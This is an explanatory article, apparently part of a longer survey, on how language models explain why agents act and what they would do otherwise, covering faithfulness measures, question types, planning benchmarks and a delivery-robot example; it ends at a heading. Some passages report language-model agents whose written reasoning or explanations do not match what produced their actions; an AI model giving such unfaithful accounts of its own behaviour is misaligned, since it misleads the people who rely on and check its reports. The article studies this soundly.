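# Language models as explainers of agent behaviour: which "why" and "what if" questions can be answered reliably

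## How agents are explained, and where the language model sits

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs are all agents. The people who use them, repair them or share the road with them often want to know why an agent did something, or what it would have done in different circumstances. Researchers increasingly use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer these questions. A language model can give a fluent answer to nearly any question, but whether the answer is true of the agent depends on where the model sits in the system and what information it receives.

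An agent's state is its situation at a given moment. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and its planner is the component that does the picking. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses the standard mathematical form, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s. In the paper's example of an agent on a slippery grid, the action "right" takes the agent to the intended tile with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slides to one side.

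Some planners are search algorithms, which try out sequences of actions on a model of the world and compare the results. Others are neural networks that have learned a policy by trial and error. Such a policy is a large array of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an action from it. Some recent planners are themselves language models.

A log is a record of what the agent observed and did. A simulator is a program that computes how the environment, and any other agents in it, respond to actions. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), the log for driving agents holds the position, velocity, bearing, acceleration and steering of every visible vehicle. The simulator only has to start from a given state, force an agent to take an action other than the one it would choose, and compute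 what follows. A log can establish what happened, but showing what would have happened requires a simulator or running the agent itself under new conditions. A simulator's results are reliable only to the extent that it resembles the world.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. This procedure has no access to the agent itself, so the answer can use the agent's log or the result of a simulation only if the input text (the prompt) contains it. Otherwise, the answer is based on what people have usually written about agents of that sort.

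### One question, from asking to follow-up

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The car brakes hard and stops, and a passenger asks, "Why did the car stop?"

The explainer first has to settle what the passenger means. She may want to know what set off the braking, or why the car stopped when it could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. The two readings call for different evidence, and a system that picks the wrong one will give a correct answer to the wrong question. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built an assistant for people planning a busy afternoon, in which a language model reduces each question to a type and a topic. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a question of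 the type "can", with shopping as its topic. They checked 100 questions by hand, and the model had both parts right in 91. Most of the failures were routing errors. In some cases the model requested a clarification it did not need. In others it sent a question that called for a computation straight to the component that writes the answers. This second error is more worrying because the reply then has no new result behind it.

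Next the explainer needs evidence. The car's log will show that the other vehicle crossed into the lane shortly before the car braked, but not that this caused the braking. A simulator can help test that. In AXIS, the system of Gyevnár and colleagues, the language model can remove a vehicle or make one act differently at a chosen moment, and the simulator replays the scene from the right point and returns the result. Such evidence can still mislead, because the sensors may have missed something that mattered or the simulated drivers may react differently from real ones. Some tools produce only approximations. One popular method, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to a decision, and Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that a draft explanation can inherit spurious correlations from such scores. Errors in the evidence are hard to catch later because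 the remaining steps only choose among the findings and phrase them.

There are usually too many findings to pass on all of them. In the main task that Fouilhé and colleagues set their users, 19 goals produced 224 separate conflicts and 313 ways of resolving them, any of which could have served as an answer. CEMA, the system in Gyevnar's *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (2024), selects among findings by calculation. It rewinds the scene to a time before the action, samples many alternative continuations, and ranks features of the scene by how closely they are associated with the action across the samples. If the car nearly always brakes when the other vehicle cuts in and rarely otherwise, the cutting-in ranks first. In the afternoon planner, a language model selects and summarises the findings, guided by worked examples in its prompt. Its summary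 could leave out the finding that mattered even if every statement in it were true. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were correct, so the 91% applies only to the interpretation of users' questions.

The language model then puts the explanation into words. The robot system in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations, to compare two plans. A language model rewrites the comparison, in which one plan takes 28.20 time units and 12 tasks and the other takes 40.35 and 18. If the model changed one figure, the answer would be wrong even though every earlier step was right. Dropping a "probably" or adding a "because" would also make it wrong, and the error would be harder to notice. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert tried to prevent such errors in *XAgent*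 (2024), a chatbot that explains a credit-scoring program, by including an instruction in the prompt to add nothing and leave nothing out. Such an instruction presumably lowers the risk but does not rule it out.

The passenger may ask a follow-up, and the explainer has to recognise whether it needs new evidence, as "What if it had kept going?" does and "Make it shorter" does not. In the afternoon-planning study, half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply, but the average was 4.3 turns, so some were much longer. Long conversations create further problems. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) examines problems that language models solved in isolation but got wrong during a conversation. The failures include invented data, constraints that change along the way, and answers that are given first and justified afterwards. *Interpreting Agentic Systems*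 (2026) adds that such a system is harder to check because its explanation comes to depend on the path the conversation took, so two people with the same doubt about the same event may get different accounts.

### Four places for the language model

Systems differ mainly in what works out the answer. In the translator design, the language model turns the question into a formal query and the result into prose, while a separate program computes the answer, as in the afternoon planner. In the investigator design, the language model chooses experiments to run on the agent and draws a conclusion from the results, as in AXIS. An interpreter of observed behaviour works only from recorded states and actions, or from a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to the agent's behaviour and explained in place of the agent. In a self-explaining planner, the language model that chose the action also gives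 the reason for it.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to the behaviour of a simulated rescue robot. The language model interprets the one branch of yes-or-no tests that applies to the robot's current state. If that branch checks only for unexplored rooms, not for rubble, the model can infer that the robot is exploring. However, the tree imitates the robot's choices and may not reflect how the robot makes them.

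With a self-explaining planner, no second system has to guess at the reasons for an action. But a language model writes its explanation by the same next-token procedure as everything else, and the text need not describe the computation that led to the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) considers separately whether an agent's conclusion follows from its written reasoning and whether its action matches that conclusion. With one agent, built on the model DeepSeek, the action departed from the conclusion it had just written in only 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. In a third of the errors made by another agent, built on the model Haiku, the agent stated plausible inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them.

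### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were confusing the two and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the program reached it.

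They also argued that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without is not enough either. Suppose a program highlights random meaningful words whenever its prediction is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works.

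Explanations can score much higher for fluency and relevance than for faithfulness. Kim and colleagues trained agents with different preferences in Crafter, an open-world game, and had several systems explain them. A plain language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, 0.98 for relevance to the question, and 0.14 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score is the rate of correct predictions under their test, not the share of true sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so they proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

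Researchers have three ways to measure this. One is to compare a language model's answers with an exact reference. Gross and Spieker use probabilistic model checking, which goes through every state an agent can reach and calculates, for instance, V(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s, and Q(s, a), the same probability if the agent takes action a first and acts as well as possible from then on. They asked three language models questions such as which action is best in a given state, and graded the answers against these values. Across seven small environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Because the questions are about the environment and not about any particular agent's policy, a language model that passes may still misdescribe the agent, though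 one that fails has no basis for a faithful explanation. The method also needs a complete formal model with finitely many states, which is available for a small grid but not for a city street.

Another approach is to intervene, by changing whatever an explanation names as decisive and running the agent again. Kim and colleagues edit a state s into a new state s′ and observe the action π(s′). Suppose a draft explanation says that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. If the agent still makes the pickaxe when there is no iron nearby, that counts against the explanation. Similarly, a tester can remove the merging vehicle and see whether the car still brakes. A negative result can mislead, though. If a pedestrian had stepped into the road at the same moment, the car would have braked with or without the merging vehicle, and the test would wrongly suggest that the vehicle played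 no part.

The remaining measure is simulation accuracy: how often someone given the explanation correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes the precision of an explanation, meaning whether the predictions it leads to are right, from its generality, meaning how many new cases it allows predictions about at all. The "someone" may be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. Because a good guesser will often be right without any help, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count only the improvement, as a fraction of the improvement that was possible:

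(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor who goes from 70% to 79% correct has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, which gives a score of 30%. For 18 recent language models explaining their own answers, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Yet between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. The models were explaining single yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so the figures may not carry over to agents that act over time. Simulation accuracy also can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same choices in every case anyone has tried, so an explanation that describes the wrong one will still predict well.

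### From templates to present systems

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that let robots describe their policies and answer questions from human co-workers, whether the controller used hand-written conditions or deep reinforcement learning. Its answers came from language templates, which Zhang and colleagues later said limited what such systems could express. Language models were first used to interpret questions. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, used one to convert free-form questions into commands for a separate program, though they were explaining classifiers of tabular data, not agents. Their best model produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of questions,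 depending on the dataset. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) applied language models to agents, using an early version of the decision-tree method. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues still filled in templates and used a language model to smooth the result, and Gyevnar announced that he would add one to CEMA to handle questions and wording. In 2025, AXIS used a language model to choose the simulations, and Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, in *ECHO*, used one to select and combine explanation tools and to generate new ones. The afternoon planner of 2026 assigns different roles to several language models and uses conventional software to compute plans and conflicts.

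Over the same years, language models also became components of the agents themselves. Montese, a doctoral researcher in Barcelona, discussed this at AAMAS 2026, an international conference on autonomous agents. She argues that language models learn to predict the next token, not the meaning of language. In her view, this weakens the causal link between a model's input and output, which explanations based on an agent's purposes depend on. She ended by asking how language-model components affect the reliability of explanations and whether it is always possible to explain reliably what an artificial agent does, questions she had yet to explore.

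## The kinds of question people ask, and what each answer requires

Montese asked whether a reliable explanation is always possible, and the answer depends partly on the question. Research on explaining agents concentrates on why-questions, but people ask many other kinds. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots folding clothes, cooking shrimp or feeding a cat, and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature it cooked the food at. Another 12.6% were about the robot's abilities, 9.8% were why-questions, 6.1% were about potential problems (including what-ifs), and 4.3% were about future actions.

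The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Questions about potential problems were rated highest, with an adjusted average of 4.01, and why-questions were second to last, with 3.58. No category fell below 3.5, so people did care about reasons. The videos lasted only 35 seconds on average and did not focus on errors, and people may care more about reasons after a robot has made a mistake.

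What people ask also depends on how they learn of the behaviour. When they read a written report, 36% of their questions were about details of what the robot did, compared with 16% when they watched a video, which showed most of those details.

Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model may make up an answer if it lacks the relevant data. It therefore helps to sort questions by the least information a faithful answer needs. The examples below concern a delivery robot that can take corridor A or corridor B.

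| Kind of question | Example | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Which corridor did you take? | A complete log |
| Why | Why did you take corridor B? | Reasons logged at the time, or a policy that someone can read or run |
| Why-not | Why B and not A? | The same, plus the measure behind the choice and how A scores on it |
| Action what-if | What would have happened if you had taken A? | A simulator, plus the policy if the agent would have had further choices to make |
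| Situation what-if | Which corridor would you have taken with more time? | A policy that someone can run, plus a simulator if the answer covers more than one choice |
| Purpose | What were you trying to achieve? | The agent's goals |
| Future plan | Where will you go next? | A stored plan, or the policy and a simulator |
| Can it be done | Can you get there in three minutes? | A model of the available actions and a method that can rule out every plan |

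The wording of a question does not always show which kind it is. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be a question about the robot's abilities or about the forks. When a second person sorted 96 of the household questions, the two sorters agreed on 79%.

### Records and reasons

A log helps answer a record question only if it contains the relevant information. One participant wanted to know whether the dishes had looked rinsed when the robot loaded them. Even a complete log of arm movements would not contain that information.

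Reasons are harder to log than events. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that grades how transparent a robot is to accident investigators. At level 2, the robot keeps a timestamped record of its sensor inputs, the user's commands and the outputs to its motors. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Recording those reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's ordinary software interface would not normally provide. An investigator with a level 3 log can see that the robot decided to turn back, but still has to work out why.

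If the robot's reasons weren't logged, the explainer has to consult the policy. If a programmer wrote the policy as a set of rules, reading the relevant rule may be enough. If the robot learned the policy, someone has to run it on varied inputs to see which changes alter the action.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, matched questions with the methods that can answer them. They drew up a list of typical questions, the XAI Question Bank, and discussed it with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. It has nine categories. Three cover a system's training data, its output and its performance, and a fourth covers how it works overall. The other five concern individual results:

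- why the system gave this result
- why it did not give another
- what it would do if the input changed
- what would have to change for it to give a different result
- what could change without altering the result

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted these categories. Another 22, such as a request for an article's summary, applied only to a particular product.

The matching shows that a method can answer one kind of question but not another. A list of the features that counted most towards a result answers "why", but Liao and colleagues do not list it as an answer to "what if". A decision tree fitted to a whole model describes in general how the model works. It can sometimes answer why, why-not and what-if questions about single cases, but Liao and colleagues caution that the approximation may not cover every case. The same caution applies to a surrogate model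 of an agent, which can match most of the agent's behaviour but differ on the decision someone asks about.

One of the designers explained why users of a supply-chain tool wanted reasons for its predictions. If the tool predicted a late delivery because of the weather, they could do nothing about it, but if the cause was something small, a phone call might fix it. If the tool gave a false reason, users would choose the wrong remedy even if the prediction was correct.

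Liao and colleagues wrote their question bank with prediction models in mind. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports that only a few later papers used the bank to study what users need. Its categories don't transfer completely to agents. A prediction model turns an input into an output, so people can only ask what would happen if the input were different. An agent's action also affects what happens to it next, so people can also ask what would happen if it acted differently.

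### Why this and not that

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that a planning system should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else?
3. Why is your plan more efficient, safe or cheap than the alternative?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why do I not need to replan now?

Someone who asks why an agent did something often wants to know why it didn't do something else. This is more likely when the plan is short, because the purpose of each step is usually obvious. In a long plan, the user may not see what a step is for. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

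Among the household questions, only 28% of the why-questions named the alternative. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls this alternative a foil and distinguishes cases by how fully the user specifies it. A user can state a complete rival plan. A user who asks why the plan leaves out a certain action has only partly specified the foil, which could be any plan containing that action. If the user asks only "why this plan?", the foil is every other plan.

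Fox and colleagues propose a procedure for use once the alternative is clear: execute the plan up to the disputed point, force the alternative, let the planner continue from there and compare the results. They illustrate this with two planetary rovers. In the original plan, which takes 53 time units, Rover 0 collects a rock sample, and a user asks why Rover 1 didn't collect it. When Rover 0 can no longer take that action, the planner finds a plan of 63 units in which Rover 1 does everything. The first answer is therefore that the alternative takes 10 units longer.

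This is correct, but the user may still wonder why Rover 0 does nothing in the new plan. When Fox and colleagues required Rover 0 to take part, the planner added a pointless drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without collecting the rock, the planner found no plan. Rover 0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carried the camera needed for the remaining task. Each run ruled something out, but someone still had to find these facts in the problem description to explain the results.

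Forcing an alternative is also technically difficult, because the planner may undo the forced action and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to return to the same state does not always help, since it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. The comparison then shows only how much worse the detour makes the plan.

A more serious difficulty is that the comparison may use a different measure from the one the agent used to choose. Suppose a planner minimised time and the user asks about cost. A later calculation may show that the chosen plan was also cheaper, but the planner did not choose it for that reason. Fox and colleagues suggest that the answer might point out that the planner used a different measure. The problem is greater with a learned policy, because the agent may never have compared the two options. A simulation can then show that the alternative would have turned out worse,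 but not why the agent avoided it.

### Two kinds of what-if

An action what-if keeps the circumstances and changes what the agent did. Answering it requires a simulator, and also the policy if the agent would have had further choices to make. A situation what-if is about how the agent would respond in different circumstances. For a single choice, running the policy on the new situation is enough. To answer "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", from the household collection, the explainer has to know both where the garment would end up and what the robot would do about it.

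For ordinary users, the draft standard lists a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if...?" function at level 4. The levels are not cumulative, so a robot could have the "what if" function without the "why" function. That makes sense, because a learned policy can produce its response to a new situation even if nobody knows why it responds that way. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that both functions went beyond the state of the art in robotics.

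One of their examples is a care-home resident who asks a robot, "What would you do if I fell down?" To answer by running the policy, the explainer has to construct the input the robot would receive, including camera images of the resident on the floor. If these images differ from what the cameras would really show, the policy may respond differently. The explainer would then be wrong about what the robot would do, even if it reported the policy's output accurately.

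### Purposes, plans and impossibility

Some agents store their goals explicitly, so an explainer can look them up, but a learned policy usually does not. Its designers know which outcomes they rewarded during training, but the policy may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward. Any answer about its purpose is therefore an interpretation of its behaviour, unless someone can find the goal inside the network.

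Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, gives examples of such interpretations from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. His method models an agent using only observations of its states and actions. The explainer can state what the agent intends to do, such as deliver soup, and how, by listing the moves the agent will make and the state each should lead to. Gimenez-Abalos was still working on questions about priorities, such as why the agent delivered soup before putting an onion in the pot.

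Questions about the future are also answered differently for planners and learned policies. A search-based planner has a list of upcoming steps, which the explainer can read out. Many learned policies produce only the next action, so the explainer has to simulate the world's response, run the policy again and repeat. The resulting forecast becomes less certain with every step.

Explaining a change of plan requires a record of the facts the plan depended on, because the list of steps alone doesn't show which assumption failed. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that was 215 time units into an inspection when it discovered that two points on its route were not connected. Its software had kept a list of the facts the remaining steps depended on, so it could identify that a step due at 401 units had become impossible and justify replanning immediately.

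When someone asks whether a task can be done, "no" is harder to establish than "yes". One workable plan proves that the task is possible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every plan. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, points out that when a planner returns nothing, there may be no solution or the planner may have failed to find one.

In classical planning, which has finitely many states and actions with known effects, a program can in principle always decide which of these is true. Sarwar studies hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as position or temperature. No program can decide the question for all such systems. His method looks for plans within a fixed bound. If it finds none, a longer plan might still exist, so an explainer that says "it can't be done" would be making an unsupported claim.

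Even a proof of impossibility may not satisfy the user. Fox and colleagues note that turning an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument is extremely difficult. People may find it more useful to know what would have to change. One of the standard planning questions in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) is which changes to the current state would make the problem solvable. Each proposed change then needs its own test.

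Questions about abilities are often simpler to answer. For "Can you wash the dishes for me too?", Wachowiak and colleagues suggest using a fixed list of capabilities or a model that predicts which tasks the robot can achieve. A list is enough to tell a user that the robot can wash dishes, but not whether it can finish them by a certain time.

### The Ladder of Intentions

Answering the same question can require examining different parts of different agents. *Ladder of Intentions* (Gimenez-Abalos, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common scheme for agents built in very different ways, which also classifies the questions that can be answered from each component. The scheme separates statements (pieces of information) from procedures (the code that uses them) and arranges both in levels.

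The statements at level 1, written S₁, are what the agent perceives. The procedure at level 1, I₁, is its policy. Applying the policy to the perceptions gives the action, I₀:

I₀ = I₁(S₁)

The policy has causes of its own. A higher procedure produced it, using information about actions and their effects:

I₁ = I₂(S₂)

The pattern continues upwards until it reaches a fixed procedure that the designers wrote. A statement that refers to statements at one level belongs at least one level higher. "I am at position (3, 24)" is a perception, so it belongs to level 1. "Going up from (3, 24) has a value of 0.7" refers to a perception and an action, so it belongs to level 2.

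People can ask three questions about a procedure at any level: what it was for, which beliefs made it seem suitable for that purpose, and why the agent held those beliefs. The procedure one level up answers the first question, and statements from that higher level answer the second. An answer to the third must cite either the experience from which the agent learned the statement or the designer's decision to supply it.

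Suppose a robot on a grid goes up. It does so to follow its policy, and it believes that going up follows the policy because it perceives itself at (3, 24). The policy's purpose is to collect reward, and going up seems a good way to do that because the move has a value of 0.7. That value came from the rewards the robot received after going up from the same position before.

Montese applies the scheme to the car that braked when another vehicle cut in. The third-level explanation is that the car had two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and prioritised safety once the other vehicle appeared. She is still working on extracting such priorities from behaviour.

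The grid robot is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from reward by trial and error. Its level 2 statements are its estimates of how good each action is in each state. Its policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. Level 3 contains the settings that control these random choices, such as a rule that makes them rarer as the estimates settle. On a small grid, a person can read the estimates from a table. In a larger world, a neural network computes them, and anyone can look up a particular value, but the reason for that value lies in the network's weights.

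A belief-desire-intention agent keeps explicit beliefs about the world, desires it might fulfil and intentions it has committed to. Its level 2 statements describe the effects of actions, for example that going up increases the second coordinate by one. A planner uses these statements to work out how to reach a goal. Priorities among goals belong to level 3. All of this is written in symbols that a programmer can inspect, so the explainer can often look up the answer.

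Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes programs and runs them to control its character. Its levels mix readable material with the model's weights:

| Level | Statements | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observations and error messages from the game: readable text | The program that controls the character: readable code |
| 2 | Feedback on how the program should change: readable text. General knowledge of the game: weights | The language model as it writes the program: readable prompt, but the computation is in the weights |
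| 3 | Progress so far and the tasks proposed next: readable text | The language model as it chooses a task: again a readable prompt and a computation in the weights |

If Voyager's character digs a hole, a programmer can find exactly which line of code is responsible. If someone asks why the program digs before it builds a shelter, the prompt shows what information the model was given when it wrote the program. It doesn't show how much each part of that information influenced the result, or what the model contributed from its training. Rerunning the model without one piece of feedback would test the influence of that piece.

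In many other language-model agents, the model picks each action directly instead of writing a program, so even the level 1 procedure is in the weights. The model writes a readable reasoning trace before acting, but the trace may leave out part of what determined the action. Such an agent's single actions can therefore be harder to explain than Voyager's, even if it produces a lot of readable text.

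The ladder shows where an answer should come from, but it does not guarantee that anyone can get that answer. Its upper levels are also less useful for an agent with a fixed policy, because they stay the same throughout the agent's life.

### Two policies with the same log

A robot has 10 minutes to deliver a parcel. Corridor A takes 4 minutes, but there is a 20% chance of a blockage, which adds 8. Corridor B always takes 7. The robot follows one of two policies:

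- **Policy 1** picks the route likeliest to be on time and, if the routes are equal in that respect, the one with the lower expected time.
- **Policy 2** never enters corridor A.

Corridor A takes 12 minutes when it is blocked, so it gets the robot there on time in only 80% of cases. Corridor B always gets it there on time, and policies 1 and 2 both choose it. The log shows the same readings, route and arrival time under either policy, and a thousand more deliveries with the same deadline would not distinguish them.

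Someone now asks which corridor the robot would have taken with a 15-minute deadline. Both routes would then be certain to arrive on time, so policy 1 compares their expected times. For corridor A this is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 minutes,

which is less than 7. Policy 1 switches to corridor A, and policy 2 stays with B.

A more varied log might have distinguished the two policies. Policy 1 chooses corridor B only when the deadline is at least 7 minutes and less than 12, so one trip with a deadline of 5 or 15 minutes would have been enough. Still, other policies could agree with policy 1 on every recorded trip and differ from it on the next one.

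A more capable explainer would not solve the problem. A language model that read the log might work out both policies and judge the first more likely, since delivery robots usually have deadlines. But that judgement is based on delivery robots in general, and it would be wrong if this robot's designers had banned it from corridor A because of a fragile floor.

A simulator does not settle the question either. It can answer the action what-if: in corridor A the robot would have taken 4 minutes with 80% probability and 12 minutes otherwise, whichever policy it had. To say what would have happened on one particular trip, the explainer would also need to know whether something was blocking the corridor. The simulation would correctly show that corridor A carried a risk of being late, and an explainer might then give this risk as the reason for choosing B. Under policy 2 that explanation would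 be false, because the robot never considered the risk.

Montese describes a related ambiguity in intention-aware policy graphs, which estimate an agent's intentions from its observed behaviour. A high score may mean that the agent favours an outcome or only that the outcome is easy to reach.

To answer the 15-minute question, someone has to run the policy with the new deadline or read its code. A log that included reasons, as at level 4 of the draft standard, might also be enough. An entry giving the chances of arriving on time as 80% and 100% would point to policy 1, and an entry recording a ban on corridor A would point to policy 2. If the log contains only readings and movements, the only faithful answer is that the robot might have taken either corridor.

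## The case for using the language model only as a translator

A language model that sees only the delivery robot's log can name the corridor the robot would supposedly take with a 15-minute deadline, even though the log doesn't determine the answer. Supporters of the translator design therefore have a conventional program compute the answer with an algorithm that has been proved correct. The language model only translates the user's question for the program and puts the result into words.

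This leaves two steps where the language model can go wrong, and people can check both. In the first, a student who asks why her timetable leaves out a course can easily tell whether the system has understood which course she means, though she would struggle to verify an argument about credits and prerequisites across eight semesters. In the second, a tester can compare the final wording with the computed result.

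### From LLM-Modulo to translation

Fouilhé and colleagues base the division of labour in their afternoon planner on the argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. On problems like those used in planning competitions, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. Models did worse when the actions and objects had misleading names. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems with the ordinary names and none with the misleading ones. Changing the names would not affect a search algorithm, so the researchers concluded that the models were probably retrieving partly remembered plans.

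Asking a model to criticise its own work did not help either. When GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two neighbours matched, self-criticism lowered its score because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had already produced. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that principled reasoning is incompatible with how a language model works, since it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is.

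Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the language model proposes a plan and external programs, called critics, check it. One critic, VAL, tests the plan against a formal description of the actions. If a critic finds an error, the model receives the error and tries again. Within 15 rounds, success reached 82% in block stacking and 70% in a delivery domain, but only about 10% in block stacking with disguised names. Every plan the loop returns has passed the checks, so it is correct to the extent that the formal description is, but the loop returns a plan only if the model proposes one that passes.

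Kambhampati and colleagues wanted language models to have a broader role than translation, in which they would also suggest plans, fill gaps in the problem and help experts write the formal description. They objected to using the models only as "glorified translators" because a solver accepts only problems that fit its formal language and may take a very long time to search.

Their objection is reasonable for planning, since a critic can reject a bad plan whatever its source. Explanations are harder to check. To confirm that a conflicting set of goals is minimal, a critic has to show that no plan achieves all of them and that some plan achieves the rest whenever any one is dropped. A program that can do this can usually find the conflict itself, in which case the language model's guess adds little.

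### Models that can plan

The best language models can now solve planning problems, though earlier ones could not. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with 30 minutes for each. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 had solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but it wrote much longer reasoning traces. This weakens the argument that language models cannot plan because they spend constant time on each token, since a model can spend more time on a harder question by writing more before it answers.

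The lead varies by domain. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while an older conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues also note that there is no guarantee that a language model's plans are valid or that it will find a plan whenever one exists.

In some tests, handing the problem to a planner no longer improves accuracy. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that plan unaided with a system in which the model writes a formal description of the problem for a conventional planner. With GPT-5.4, the planner system got perfect results on three of four problem sets and over 90% on the fourth, while the unaided model did much worse. With Gemini-3-flash, both methods averaged about 97%.

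However, explanations often need more than a valid plan. For instance, an answer that compares the agent's plan with the best alternative is right only if that alternative is the best one. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models four-by-four puzzles with known shortest solutions, and asked for the shortest complete solution in one response, without tools. On puzzles that needed 10 to 40 moves, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 found a solution in all of their 960 attempts, but a shortest solution in only 27%, 24% and 10% of them, respectively. Astra's solutions were on average about 8 moves too long on these puzzles, and about 71 moves too long on a separate set that needed 50 or 60 moves.

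An explainer that relied on such a plan could tell the user that an alternative takes twice as long as it really does. A model that could write and run a search program would presumably do better, but the answer would again come from a conventional program.

Language models are also weak at recognising when a task can't be done. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested models on 50 planning problems described in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it could plan in advance. Across the whole experiment, the models recognised an unsolvable problem in fewer than 10% of attempts.

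These were older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and this weakness may be fixable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsolvable problems caught 87.5% of those in its test. The model outperformed the much larger DeepSeek and Gemini models, though it still missed one in eight.

The case for using the language model only as a translator now rests less on what language models cannot do than on whether people can trace an answer to its grounds. A solver that finds no solution can return the few requirements that conflict, and a sceptical user can drop one of them and run the solver again. A language model's answer that no solution exists may be equally correct, but the user has only the model's own argument for it. A model could also write a formal proof of impossibility for another program to check, but the user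 would then be trusting the checker.

Besides, a language model that finds an excellent route for the delivery robot has not thereby learned why the robot took corridor B.

### Conflicts in a family's afternoon

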